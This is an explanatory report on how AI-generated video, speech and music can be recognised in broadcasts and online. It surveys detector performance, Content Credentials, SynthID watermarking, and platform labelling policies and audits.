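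In a similar game in 2021, players recognised 72.7% of real recordings. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. This is plausible, but the real clips probably came from different collections in the two years, and noisier clips could explain part of the drop. The players were also volunteers who learned the right answer after each clip, so they may have been better at the task than ordinary viewers.

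The usual cues are also becoming less useful. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners to 16 scam-call clips relied on hesitations, tone and expressiveness, all of which speech generators can now imitate, and scored below chance. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that listening tests nearly always use short, isolated sentences. A sitcom gives its audience more speech to judge, and badly timed replies over twenty minutes could reveal generated audio that listeners would miss in a single sentence.

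### Music, laughter and dubbing in a finished soundtrack

A television soundtrack mixes speech, music and effects, and each can hide signs of AI generation in the others. In *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring*, López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (2026) mixed music with speech to match the loudness patterns of real television. The best detector's F1 score, which is high only if both precision and recall are high, was 88.9% on music alone but 33.2% on very quiet music under speech. Two of the detectors fell to 72% when they were given only two seconds of music, about the length of a jingle between scenes.

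The same group then tested 40 hours of real broadcasts. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector trained on clean songs had an F1 of 99.2% on such songs and 18.6% on television. If nearly all its flags on television were correct, it caught only about 10% of the generated music. Training with added speech raised the television F1 to 47.2%.

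The detector had already flagged a clean copy of every generated song in the collection, so broadcasting must have caused the drop by hiding the traces. But the recordings came from a monitoring archive that compresses sound to about 40 kbit/s and removes everything above 4,000 Hz. An ordinary television signal has much better sound quality. Recording at the archive's quality would also remove both CosyVoice2 peaks.

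Audience laughter covers the ends of lines with noise at many frequencies, which might hide peaks much as white noise did in Afchar and colleagues' test. A character who laughs while speaking could cause a separate problem. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most research on speech detectors uses neutral, read speech, and its team knew of no systematic test with emotional voices from the newest generators. Shouting, sarcasm and funny accents are normal in comedy, and a detector might mistake any of them for a sign of generation, or miss a fake that contains them.

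In a dubbed programme, a detector's result for the voices may not apply to the pictures. If human actors dubbed *No Big Deal* into German, a speech detector could correctly classify the voices as real even though every picture was generated. In an AI dub of a filmed sitcom, the voices would be generated and the pictures real. Language can also affect a detector's accuracy. One detector that Li and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 1.4% in Hebrew and 80.4% in French, though some of the language samples were small.

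### The whole upload or a single clip

Deezer has advantages over a viewer judging one clip. It receives the complete song, usually without anyone talking over it, and can compare it with the rest of the album. About half of new uploads are generated, so a flag is likely to be right. Deezer can also generate songs with each new version of Suno, retrain its detector and scan old uploads again. Suspicious streaming patterns give it a separate reason to investigate an account.

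A viewer usually has a compressed excerpt with several sounds mixed together, and doesn't know how common fakes are among similar clips. If an online detector labelled the excerpt "real", that would be very weak evidence, because compression alone often produces that result.

A viewer can sometimes check a programme's music by matching an excerpt to a released track with a song-recognition app, then seeing whether Deezer has tagged the album. López-Ayala and colleagues used the same kind of matching to find known songs in broadcasts. The method doesn't work for speech or for music written specially for the programme.

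A broadcaster that buys a comedy can ask for the dialogue separately from the music and effects. Producers who sell programmes abroad often supply them this way so that other channels can dub the dialogue. Testing these tracks before they are mixed and compressed would avoid many of the problems that defeat detectors on the finished episode.

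## Content Credentials and SynthID: marks carried in the file

A broadcaster that asks for separate dialogue and music tracks could also ask for the original file the generator produced for each shot. That file may carry a mark showing its origin, so nobody has to infer it from the pixels or sound. The two main marking systems are Content Credentials and SynthID, Google's watermark. Content Credentials are a detailed, signed record stored with the file, but ordinary processing easily destroys them. SynthID is a faint signal in the picture or sound itself. It survives much more processing, but a checker learns little from it beyond the fact that a participating company's AI made or edited the content.

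### What a Content Credential contains

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes the standard behind Content Credentials. Suppose that a generator makes a five-second shot of two office workers for a sitcom. If the generator supports the standard, it does five things:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One would record the shot's creation, and a field called digitalSourceType would identify AI as the source.
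2. It computes a hash, a short string of digits derived from the file's contents, and adds it as another assertion. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold.
5. It stores the whole package, called a manifest, in the video file.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, distinguishes the software that signs the claim from the signer it acts for. For this shot, the signer would probably be the company that runs the generator, not the sitcom's writer.

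To check the file, software recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. It then uses the signer's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the claim, and looks for the signer on a trust list. C2PA (2025) describes a second trust list for time-stamp authorities, which independently confirm the time of signing.

### Valid, broken and missing credentials

A valid credential proves that the file and its record have not changed since signing and that the signer is on a trust list, but not that the record is true or complete. C2PA gives the example of someone who crops a picture in software that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in software that does. The new record may not mention the crop, but whoever signs it implicitly vouches for the result. Similarly, a generated shot that has lost its credentials could end up in a correctly signed programme whose record doesn't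 mention AI.

The value of a credential therefore depends heavily on the signer. A viewer who trusts a broadcaster can be confident that a clip with its signature came from it, but learns much less from a valid signature by an unfamiliar company. The core standard also leaves out the identity of the people involved, partly to protect their privacy, so naming a writer or director requires an extension.

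If the hash doesn't match, the file has changed since it was signed, but the change may be harmless, such as making a smaller copy for a phone. One researcher told IPTC that credentials made under early versions of the standard no longer work with recent checking software. A channel that repeats a sitcom in ten years may therefore need to keep old checking software or sign the programme again.

As with other marks, missing credentials don't show whether AI made a file, and most older recordings never had any. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that it doesn't want to create a two-tier system in which such media are always less trusted.

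### How SynthID marks a picture

Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and extended it to text and video the following year (Google DeepMind, 2024). The fullest technical account is *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). It covers still images, but the team expects its conclusions about deployment to hold for audio too. By 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

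The system has two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes across a finished picture. The decoder scores how likely a picture is to carry the mark. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same watermark with any generator.

The developers train the two networks together. If x is a picture, f(x) the marked copy, g the decoder and τ a random everyday change such as compression or cropping, training tries to minimise the average of

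ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where +1 means "marked", −1 means "not marked" and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first part penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The limit ε restricts how different the marked copy may look, as measured by d. With a higher limit the encoder can make stronger changes, which survive rougher treatment but are easier to see.

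Gowal and colleagues relied on human judgement because they found that automatic measures of picture quality missed obvious flaws. Team members compared original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. Outside raters also gave 10,000 judgements on 1,000 generated images for SynthID-O, the version that Google supplies to partners. Half of the judgements were on marked copies. SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any of its rivals. StegaStamp added the most, although it was among the best at surviving noise and compression.

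The mark can also carry a message, such as which generator made the picture. A longer message is harder to hide and to recover, so message length is a third factor in the trade-off. SynthID-O fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

Some pictures have little room for a hidden signal. Gowal and colleagues give logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and nearly uniform images as examples, and say the system can leave them unmarked. A title card or very simple cartoon could therefore lack a mark even if it came from a generator that normally adds one.

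### How often it fails

To compare SynthID-O with seven versions of five other watermarks, the team altered 10,000 photographs in 30 ways. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the most severe changes. The shares of marked pictures detected were as follows:

| Type of change, at its most severe | SynthID-O | The seven others |
|---|---|---|
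| Colour | 100.0% | 66.2% to 99.8% |
| Text or logos on top | 100.0% | 98.8% to 100.0% |
| Loss of picture quality | 99.99% | 76.2% to 100.0% |
| Geometric changes, such as cropping | 99.97% | 15.3% to 76.0% |
| Several changes together | 98.1% | 4.2% to 56.0% |

These are excellent results, but Google chose the changes and ran the comparison itself. The developers of the other watermarks trained them for different sets of changes, so a list chosen by someone else might narrow the gap. The test also used still photographs, so it didn't cover video compression.

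Reading the hidden message was harder than detecting the mark. After several severe changes to the same picture, SynthID-O recovered 89.5% of the message bits on average. A checker might therefore know that a picture came from a participating company but not which one, unless the message included enough repetition to correct the errors.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is much lower than the 5% used in most of the detector tests above. Google could choose a stricter threshold for public use, but its detector would then miss more marks.

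For deployment, Gowal and colleagues recommend a method that makes no assumptions about how scores are distributed. The operator collects n unmarked pictures and counts how many of them, m, score at least as high as the new one. Then

p = (1 + m) / (n + 1)

and the software flags the picture only if p is at or below the chosen error rate. With 9,999 unmarked pictures and an error rate of 0.1%, no more than nine may score as high. A similar calculation with marked pictures shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked one. If it is plausible for both groups, the software can decline to answer, which is better than guessing when a file is in poor condition.

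### Who can check, and which companies take part

Google first offered its detector to a small group of testers, including journalists. By late 2026 it had opened the detector to everyone, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Users can upload an image, video or audio file to it, or ask about the file in Gemini, Search or Chrome. According to Google's *SynthID Detector*, the results also show which segments of an audio file, or which areas of an image, probably carry the mark. This would help with a soundtrack in which only one character has a synthetic voice.

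The dedicated detector is probably safer than the chatbot. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes Gemini's answer as combining the watermark check with the model's own reasoning, and the two can conflict. In January The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI, then called the picture authentic, then said that Google's AI had not made it. In July Lead Stories (2026) found that when users uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini kept repeating the result for the first. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed this fault. Neither case shows that the watermark failed, but a user who relied on the chatbot's answer would have been misled.

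Google's tools also mark material they have only edited, so a positive result doesn't mean a video is fully AI-generated. A filmed scene with a generated background could carry the same watermark as a scene from *No Big Deal*. Gowal and colleagues list partly marked content among the problems that need more work.

InfoQ (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, Kakao, ElevenLabs and Nvidia were adopting SynthID, which Nvidia planned to use in its Cosmos models. Google DeepMind later listed OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and "soon" Apple as partners whose content the public detector recognises. ElevenLabs isn't on that list, which may be incomplete. Its absence matters for radio because CADA used ElevenLabs software to clone Thy's voice. Neither list includes Kling or ByteDance's Seedance, whose clips the RA-Bench reviewers found hardest to recognise.

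OpenAI adds both kinds of mark. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* mentions this only for its images, so it may not apply to everything OpenAI's models make. OpenAI's reason for using both is that Content Credentials carry more information while the watermark is more likely to survive. (The EU code's request for two layers of marking rests on similar reasoning.)

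### One shot on its way to the viewer

Suppose that the shot of the two office workers comes from a generator that adds both marks. Its likely fate is different at each stage of production:

| Stage | Content Credentials | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Export from the generator | Present | Present |
| Editing with other shots | Survive only if the editing software supports them | Very likely to survive, but only in this shot |
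| Colour grading | Need a new signed record | Very likely to survive |
| Broadcast encoding | Unlikely to reach most viewers | Likely to survive, with little public evidence |
| Upload to a video site | Often removed or invalidated | Likely to survive |
| Screen recording | Lost | Likely to survive if the picture is still good |

Editing produces a new file that doesn't match the old hash. Software that supports the standard therefore lists the shot as an "ingredient" of the programme. It checks the shot's credentials when the editor imports it, records the result and signs a new manifest. IPTC demonstrated this process in a video about its Toronto summit in April 2026. The makers filmed interviews with a Sony camera that signs its recordings, then used Adobe Premiere to combine them with a generated clip that Adobe Firefly had signed. The broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada signed the finished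 video. The record distinguishes the filmed material from the generated clip, which a single "AI-generated" label would not do. Viewers can't repeat the check on the Firefly clip because the finished file doesn't contain the original clip.

The record is harder to preserve in a sitcom, which may have hundreds of shots from several generators, because a single tool that doesn't support Content Credentials can remove it. Avid (2025), which makes editing software, keeps the manifest in a separate file alongside the video when a newsroom uses older tools. That is useful inside an organisation, but someone has to keep the two files together.

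Cutting and colour grading should do little harm to the watermark. In the colour test, the detector found SynthID-O in every picture, even at the most severe settings, and it found the mark in nearly every picture after geometric changes. The watermark in the sound may be more vulnerable, because the editor will usually mix the marked voice with music and effects. Google has published no comparable results for mixed soundtracks.

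Broadcast encoding is harder to assess. A video codec saves space by predicting each frame from its neighbours and storing rounded corrections, and the rounding can weaken a faint watermark. *COVER* (2026) argues that earlier designers treated compression as one kind of damage among many, although nearly every real video is compressed. Its own watermark is placed in a video model's compressed numerical representation of the video instead of in fine pixel detail. SynthID may survive broadcast encoding well, but its published results for still photographs can't establish that.

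Content Credentials have only recently become available for live and broadcast video. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) reports that version 2.3 of the standard defined how to sign live video. Broadcasters still need equipment that can carry the credentials to the viewer's screen. Japanese broadcasters cannot yet send them over the air, according to Kodera's Japanese article *AI Disinformation Spreading in Ukraine* (2026). In November, SMPTE, which sets technical standards for film and television, published a report on content authenticity. Priestley's *SMPTE Publishes Engineering Report on Content Authenticity* (2026) describes the report's recommendations as covering "potential standards development", which suggests that much of this work lies ahead.

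When someone uploads the programme, the site normally makes new copies in several sizes. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) lists upload systems, re-encoding, resizing and screenshots among the things that strip or invalidate a manifest. A site could read the credentials before making its copies and show viewers a label, but it may not do so.

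A screen recording is a new file, so it doesn't carry the original's Content Credentials. The best real example of a watermark surviving copying is a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell that spread in July 2026. The Next Web reported that SynthID was still detectable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared them on several platforms. However, this was a still image rather than a video, and one case doesn't establish a survival rate, particularly as hoaxes whose marks disappeared tend to go unreported.

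For video, researchers usually simulate the recording. *SPDMark* (2025), a paper on a different watermark, describes a typical procedure: shrink the picture to 70% of its size, enlarge it again, add noise, darken the edges and compress the result heavily. Filming a television from a sofa would also add tilt, reflections and flicker, so a watermark that survives the simulation might not survive real filming.

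A watermark checker can look for marks in many shots across a whole episode. Suppose it tests one frame from each of 288 shots at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A filmed sitcom would produce a false flag about once every three or four episodes. If encoding destroyed nine in ten marks in a generated sitcom, the checker would still find about 29 per episode. The errors may not be independent, and an editor may have used some generated shots in a mostly filmed programme. Even so, if the generators added the mark, the gap between filmed and generated episodes is far larger than for the detectors in RA-Bench.

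### Finding a lost record again

If a video loses its Content Credentials but keeps its watermark, software can use a key in the watermark to find the original manifest in an online repository. Software can also find the manifest without any change to the video, by calculating a fingerprint, which is a compact description of the pictures or sound, and comparing it with a registry of known files. C2PA calls both methods "soft bindings" because they connect a record to recognisable content instead of to an exact file.

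The main danger is attaching somebody else's record to a file. With fingerprints, this is much more likely when the registry is large. If a method makes one false match in every 10 million comparisons and the registry holds 10 million files, each lookup produces one wrong match on average. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 35 fingerprint methods and found that, at this error rate, the best one detected 75.5% of altered images.

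False matches can also occur with watermarks. TrustMark, a publicly available watermark, has a built-in detector that flagged between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. On one frame from each of 288 filmed shots, that would mean between 17 and 44 false flags. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise checkers to look for a particular message instead of asking whether any mark is present. If the bits from unmarked content behaved like independent coin tosses, the chance that at least k of n would match the expected message is

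P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, for i = k to n

Requiring 74 matches in a 100-bit message keeps this chance below one in a million. Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits don't behave like fair coin tosses, so they prefer to set the threshold with unmarked pictures. The expected-message test also requires knowing the message in advance, and a viewer with an unfamiliar clip may not know it.

Watermarks and fingerprints fail on different files, so using both helps. In a test of both on the same altered media, the combination recovered 69% of image copies. Fingerprints did better on audio, and watermarks did better on video. The two can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, ISCC, so much that 62.0% of the images no longer matched their originals. A producer who uses both should therefore calculate the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

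The benchmark covered only openly available watermarks, so its results don't apply directly to SynthID. In September 2026, C2PA's list of soft bindings contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints, so someone checking a file that appears unmarked would have to try many decoders, some of which may not be public, to be sure it has no mark.

### Generators that add no mark, and forged marks

Marks depend on the companies and people who run generators to add them. The Next Web notes that SynthID can't identify images from tools outside the scheme, including open-source models. Nobody can make everyone who runs such a model add a mark. ModeLabs has not named the generators it used for *No Big Deal*, so a negative SynthID result for that sitcom wouldn't show whether it was AI-generated.

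Deliberate attacks are also a different problem from accidental cropping. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that invisible watermarks in pixels can be removed, and Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible. Google aims to make attacks difficult and expensive, which would stop many casual hoaxers. Well-funded ones would still have a reason to try, or to use a generator that doesn't add a mark.

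Forging a mark can do more harm than removing one. Someone could add a false AI mark to genuine footage of a crime, giving the culprit an excuse to dismiss it. Gowal and colleagues train SynthID to tie each watermark to the picture it marks, which makes it harder to copy to another picture. They also suggest checking that the picture matches a stored fingerprint of one of the generator's outputs. But keeping a fingerprint of every output is expensive, and false matches increase as the collection grows. A company might therefore have to delete fingerprints after a time.

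Content Credentials are vulnerable to the opposite forgery, in which AI-generated material carries a record saying that it came from a real camera. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published in August, included an AI-generated image with valid credentials from a phone camera and a video that YouTube wrongly described as captured with a camera. A signature can be mathematically sound even when the device that produced it is not secure. A trust list helps only if its managers can remove compromised signers quickly, and removing a popular phone would also cast doubt on its owners' genuine recordings.

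### Certifying camera footage instead

Some broadcasters and camera makers want to focus on proving that real footage is real. Kodera describes this as a reversal of C2PA's expected role, now that generated video can be indistinguishable from real footage. An important advantage of this approach is that it doesn't need the cooperation of every generator company or of the people making fakes. News organisations already have a good reason to prove where their footage came from.

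In 2025, Sony introduced a professional camcorder that writes C2PA metadata into video files. In September, Sony and the news agency Reuters demonstrated a nearly live system that preserves this metadata from recording to distribution (Sony, 2026). IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* says that a signed record can also expose an old clip presented as new, such as footage of electoral fraud from another country ten years earlier. An AI detector would not catch such a clip because the footage is genuine.

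YouTube has shown viewers a "Captured with a camera" notice since 2024. PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future for Video* (2024) explains that every tool from camera to upload had to support version 2.1 or later of the standard, and that no edit could break the chain of provenance. These conditions make the notice more meaningful but exclude most genuine videos, including archive recordings and footage a witness shot on an old phone. If audiences came to treat uncertified footage as fake, people without supported equipment would find it harder to be believed.

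Certification also can't show that a scene was honest, because a camera can correctly certify a staged event. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) imply this in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem* when they argue that provenance can't decide for people what to believe. This matters much less in comedy, where viewers expect the events to be staged and may only want to know whether the actors are real. A producer who hires a cast could use signed camera footage as evidence that the actors are real, as long as the record also showed any later replacement of faces or voices.

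## Platform labels: whether they appear and what they do to viewers

Most viewers will never check a file for a signature or watermark, so they depend on the site where they watch to check it and show a label. YouTube, TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, all promise such labels, and these have become much more common since 2025. But in an audit of posts from August 2026, only a third of the realistic fakes found through searches on subjects such as war and politics were labelled. Research suggests that labels help people recognise AI-generated content, but that the content can still influence them.

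### What an uploader must declare

Whether a video needs a label depends mainly on how realistic it looks, and fiction isn't exempt. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to say when they have used AI to make or meaningfully alter photorealistic material. It lists four cases: making a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, altering footage of a real event or place, generating a realistic scene that never happened, and creating music that is the main focus of the video. Creators don't have to disclose clearly unrealistic content, such as someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world, or changes that YouTube considers minor, such as beauty filters, sharpening and AI help with a script.

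Under these rules *No Big Deal* should carry a label, because it shows lifelike people in scenes that never happened. A cartoon made from the same script probably wouldn't need one, even if AI generated every frame.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) compare the rules of four platforms in *Drowning in AI Slop*. TikTok's rule covers AI-generated or significantly edited content with realistic-looking scenes or people, and a clear caption, watermark or sticker counts as disclosure. Rodrigue (2026), in *TikTok AI disclosure policy*, adds that the rule applies to images and audio as well as video. X offers creators a label but doesn't require them to use it.

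Meta tightened its labelling rules on 2 December 2026. Its earlier help page required a label on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but exempted images. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that realistic images now need one too. Minor AI edits and clearly stylised material, such as cartoons, are exempt, according to Sunnetci (2026) in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*.

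| | YouTube | TikTok | Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators must declare | Photorealistic scenes, meaningful changes to real footage, AI music that is the main focus | Realistic-looking scenes or people, realistic audio | Realistic images, video and audio |
| Exempt | Unrealistic or animated scenes, minor edits | Basic editing | Cartoons and other stylised material, minor edits |
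| The platform labels by itself | Output of its own AI tools, files with Content Credentials, anything its internal detector flags | Output of its own AI effects, files with Content Credentials | Output of its own AI tools, files with recognised AI signals |
| Where the label appears | On or below the player, or only in the expanded description | On the post | On the post, or only in the description or a menu |

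A comedian who narrates a sketch with a realistic AI clone of his own voice would have to disclose it on Facebook and Instagram but not on YouTube. YouTube lets creators clone their own voice for voiceovers and dubs without saying so, while Meta says a reel with a realistic AI voiceover needs a label. The AI dramas about talking fruit on TikTok and Instagram are harder to classify. Harrison Dupré mentions them as an example of what Instagram will leave alone because they are obviously unreal, but their voices may sound entirely human.

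Instagram also has a label for whole accounts that feature an AI-generated person. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* said people disliked coming across a profile that seemed human "only to find out later" that it was AI-generated. Channel 4 deliberately gave *Dispatches* viewers the same experience by waiting to tell them that a person who seemed human was AI-generated.

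In May 2026 YouTube improved the placement of its labels for realistic AI content. They now appear directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. If ModeLabs and Dickinson declared their use of AI, people who found *No Big Deal* through its promotional Shorts should have seen a label. In October YouTube extended labelling to AI-generated songs in its main app and on its music service, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*.

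YouTube creators can remove most automatic labels that they think are wrong. The exceptions are labels on content made with YouTube's own AI tools, labels that YouTube staff applied after review, and labels on files with C2PA metadata. Read literally, the last exception would prevent a journalist from removing a wrong label from genuine footage if the camera had signed it with C2PA metadata. Music Business Worldwide describes the exception as covering only metadata that marks a file as fully AI-generated, which is the more sensible reading.

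### Test uploads in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can test automatic labels by uploading generated files without disclosing that they are AI-generated. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a notice that read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. Viewers had to open the video's description to see it. All eight platforms removed the credentials from the file.

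A single clip can't establish a failure rate, and not every platform had broken a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta had promised this only for images. The result is still striking because the test was easy, since nobody had tried to hide where the video came from.

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Pinterest, the best of the five at labelling images, reached 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators.

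Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67% of the files, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Results depended partly on the device used for the upload, which viewers cannot know.

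Rijsbosch and colleagues did a similar test on 21 September 2026 with ten generators. They asked each for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street, which produced 17 files because some tools made only one of the two. They uploaded these from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled | Videos alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) | 6 of 8 |
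| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) | 6 of 8 |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) | 5 of 8 |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) | 3 of 8 |
| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) | 20 of 32 |

Instagram's improvement since March is probably real. A fair comparison has to use only the three companies whose tools Indicator tested, and Instagram labelled all five of those companies' files in September. At its March rate of 15 successes in 105, five in a row would be extremely unlikely.

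YouTube's record is less consistent. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March. In September, however, it missed a Sora video that carried valid Content Credentials. TikTok also missed the video, while Instagram and X labelled it, so platforms again differed in whether they labelled a Sora clip with credentials.

The platforms also seem to use more than metadata. The two files from the generator Luma had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark, yet YouTube labelled the video and Instagram labelled the image. Kling, whose clips were among the hardest for people to recognise as AI-generated in RA-Bench, got a label only for its video, and only on TikTok.

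Excluding the Luma files, 52 of the uploads carried a machine-readable sign of AI origin, and the platforms missed 18 of them. These conditions favoured the platforms, since a person who wants to deceive can remove the metadata before uploading. The sample was small and came from one account on one day, so the differences between platforms could easily change in a repeat test.

### What appears in real feeds

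Ordinary posts are a harder test because some creators declare their use of AI, some forget and some remove the evidence. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for 15 words connected with risks to society, such as "war", "trump" and "storm", and five connected with AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then checked a random sample of 500 posts for deepfakes, as European Union law defines them, with at least two judging each post.

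They found 75, of which 43 were among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43 had a platform label. With so few posts, the true labelling rate for such material could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly half. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Labels were more common on posts from the AI-related searches, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also willing to tell the platform that they used AI.

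The researchers called a post generated only if they saw clear signs of it. They probably missed the best fakes, and if those also lacked labels, the platforms did worse than the figures suggest. Five posts that the researchers couldn't confidently call generated did have a platform label, so the software sometimes knew more than they did. (Or it was wrong, which nobody could check.)

Sound can mislead people without any fake picture. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media no one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video that showed the White House while a voice like Donald Trump's berated his Cabinet. The video had no AI label, and more than 3 million people saw it within days. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues would not have counted such a video, because they judged only the pictures.

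Creators apply a smaller share of TikTok's AI labels than they did in 2025. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by AI Forensics, found that creators had applied all but one of the TikTok labels in its sample. A year later, creators had applied only 37% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok, and 42% on Instagram. YouTube's labels also became much more common on videos uploaded after it introduced its internal detector in May, though the researchers can't rule out that people simply uploaded more AI content.

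Many labels are still hard to see. TikTok and X show the label to everyone who watches a labelled video, but 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's were only in the post description. Viewers have to open the description to find them, and few would do that unless they already suspected the video was AI-generated.

### A real photograph labelled "Made with AI"

In October 2026 Brendan Keefe, an investigative reporter at the Atlanta television station WANF, posted an old picture with memories of covering the Enron scandal 25 years earlier. A "Made with AI" label appeared under it. Keefe deleted the post and reposted it with the blurry original. FTVLive's *That Pesky AI Label* (2026) infers that he had used AI to sharpen the picture. The article doesn't name the platform, but the wording matches a label on X that users can't click for an explanation.

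The label may have been accurate about the software, since an enhancement tool has to add detail that a blurry picture doesn't contain, and a strong one may redraw a face. But people who saw "Made with AI" could reasonably have concluded that the scene itself was invented, which would have been a worse mistake than not knowing about the sharpening. YouTube avoids this problem by treating sharpening, upscaling and repairing video as minor edits.

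Meta had the same problem on a much larger scale. In May 2024 it began labelling posts "Made with AI", then found the label was appearing on content with only minor AI edits. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* says this surprised many creators, so Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording did not imply that anyone had faked a post, but it was also less informative for viewers. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes a further change, which Meta announced that September, for photographers who had used an AI feature in Lightroom or Photoshop to adjust a real photo.

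Using one label for both retouched and fully generated content misleads viewers, because the two should change their beliefs in different ways. Suppose 100 posts carry the label, and 70 are genuine photographs with small repairs while 30 show events that never happened. A viewer who distrusts all of them is wrong about the 70, and one who has learned to ignore the label is wrong about the 30. Better detection wouldn't help, since all 100 labels are technically correct.

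Meta puts a label on the post if the file's signal indicates that AI created the content, but puts the information in a menu if AI only modified it. This spares photographers a label on the post for AI edits, but a modification can be very serious. A face swap that puts a politician into a real crime scene modifies real footage, so its notice could end up in the menu while a harmless generated street scene gets a label on the post. The creator is supposed to declare the face swap but is the person least likely to do so.

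The explanation behind TikTok's label can include whether a post is "AI-modified" or "AI-generated". This distinction is useful, but viewers have to tap the label to see it.

### Few people click

During 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed "AI info" labels more than 380 billion times and Instagram more than a trillion times, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Users acted on a label, such as by clicking to learn more, about 26 million times on Facebook and 60 million times on Instagram. That is roughly once per 15,000 displays on Facebook and once per 17,000 on Instagram. On Threads, Meta's much smaller text-based network, the rate was about once per 300 displays.

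These figures show that an explanation behind a click will reach almost nobody, so whatever viewers need to know has to be in the few words on the post. The lack of clicks doesn't mean people ignored the labels, since a person who has understood a label has no need to click on it. Meta also counted a display whenever the label appeared on the screen, even if nobody looked at it.

Researchers distinguish process-based labels, which describe how content was made (for example, "AI-generated"), from harm-based labels, which warn of its likely effect (for example, "This may mislead you"). In their review of earlier research, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite Wittenberg and colleagues (2024) and Epstein and colleagues (2023) on the trade-off between the two.

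A case Meta recounts shows where a process label fails. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, edited to loop one moment so that it suggested inappropriate behaviour. The editor hadn't used AI, so "AI-generated" would have been false, but the clip was plainly misleading. AI did make the pictures in the sitcom *No Big Deal*, but a harm-based label would be silly there because nobody is likely to come away with a false belief about a real event.

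Harm-based labels need someone to judge what is misleading, which is hard to automate and easy to dispute. Process labels are more practical for a platform that reads marks in files, but they work best if viewers don't mistake them for a judgment of whether the content is true. Studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that people are often confused about what AI labels mean.

### Influence after a warning

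Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way to tell people it was fake, according to The Washington Post. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite three further studies with encouraging results. In one of these, Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2026) found that users generally value the labels and want them on all AI-generated content.

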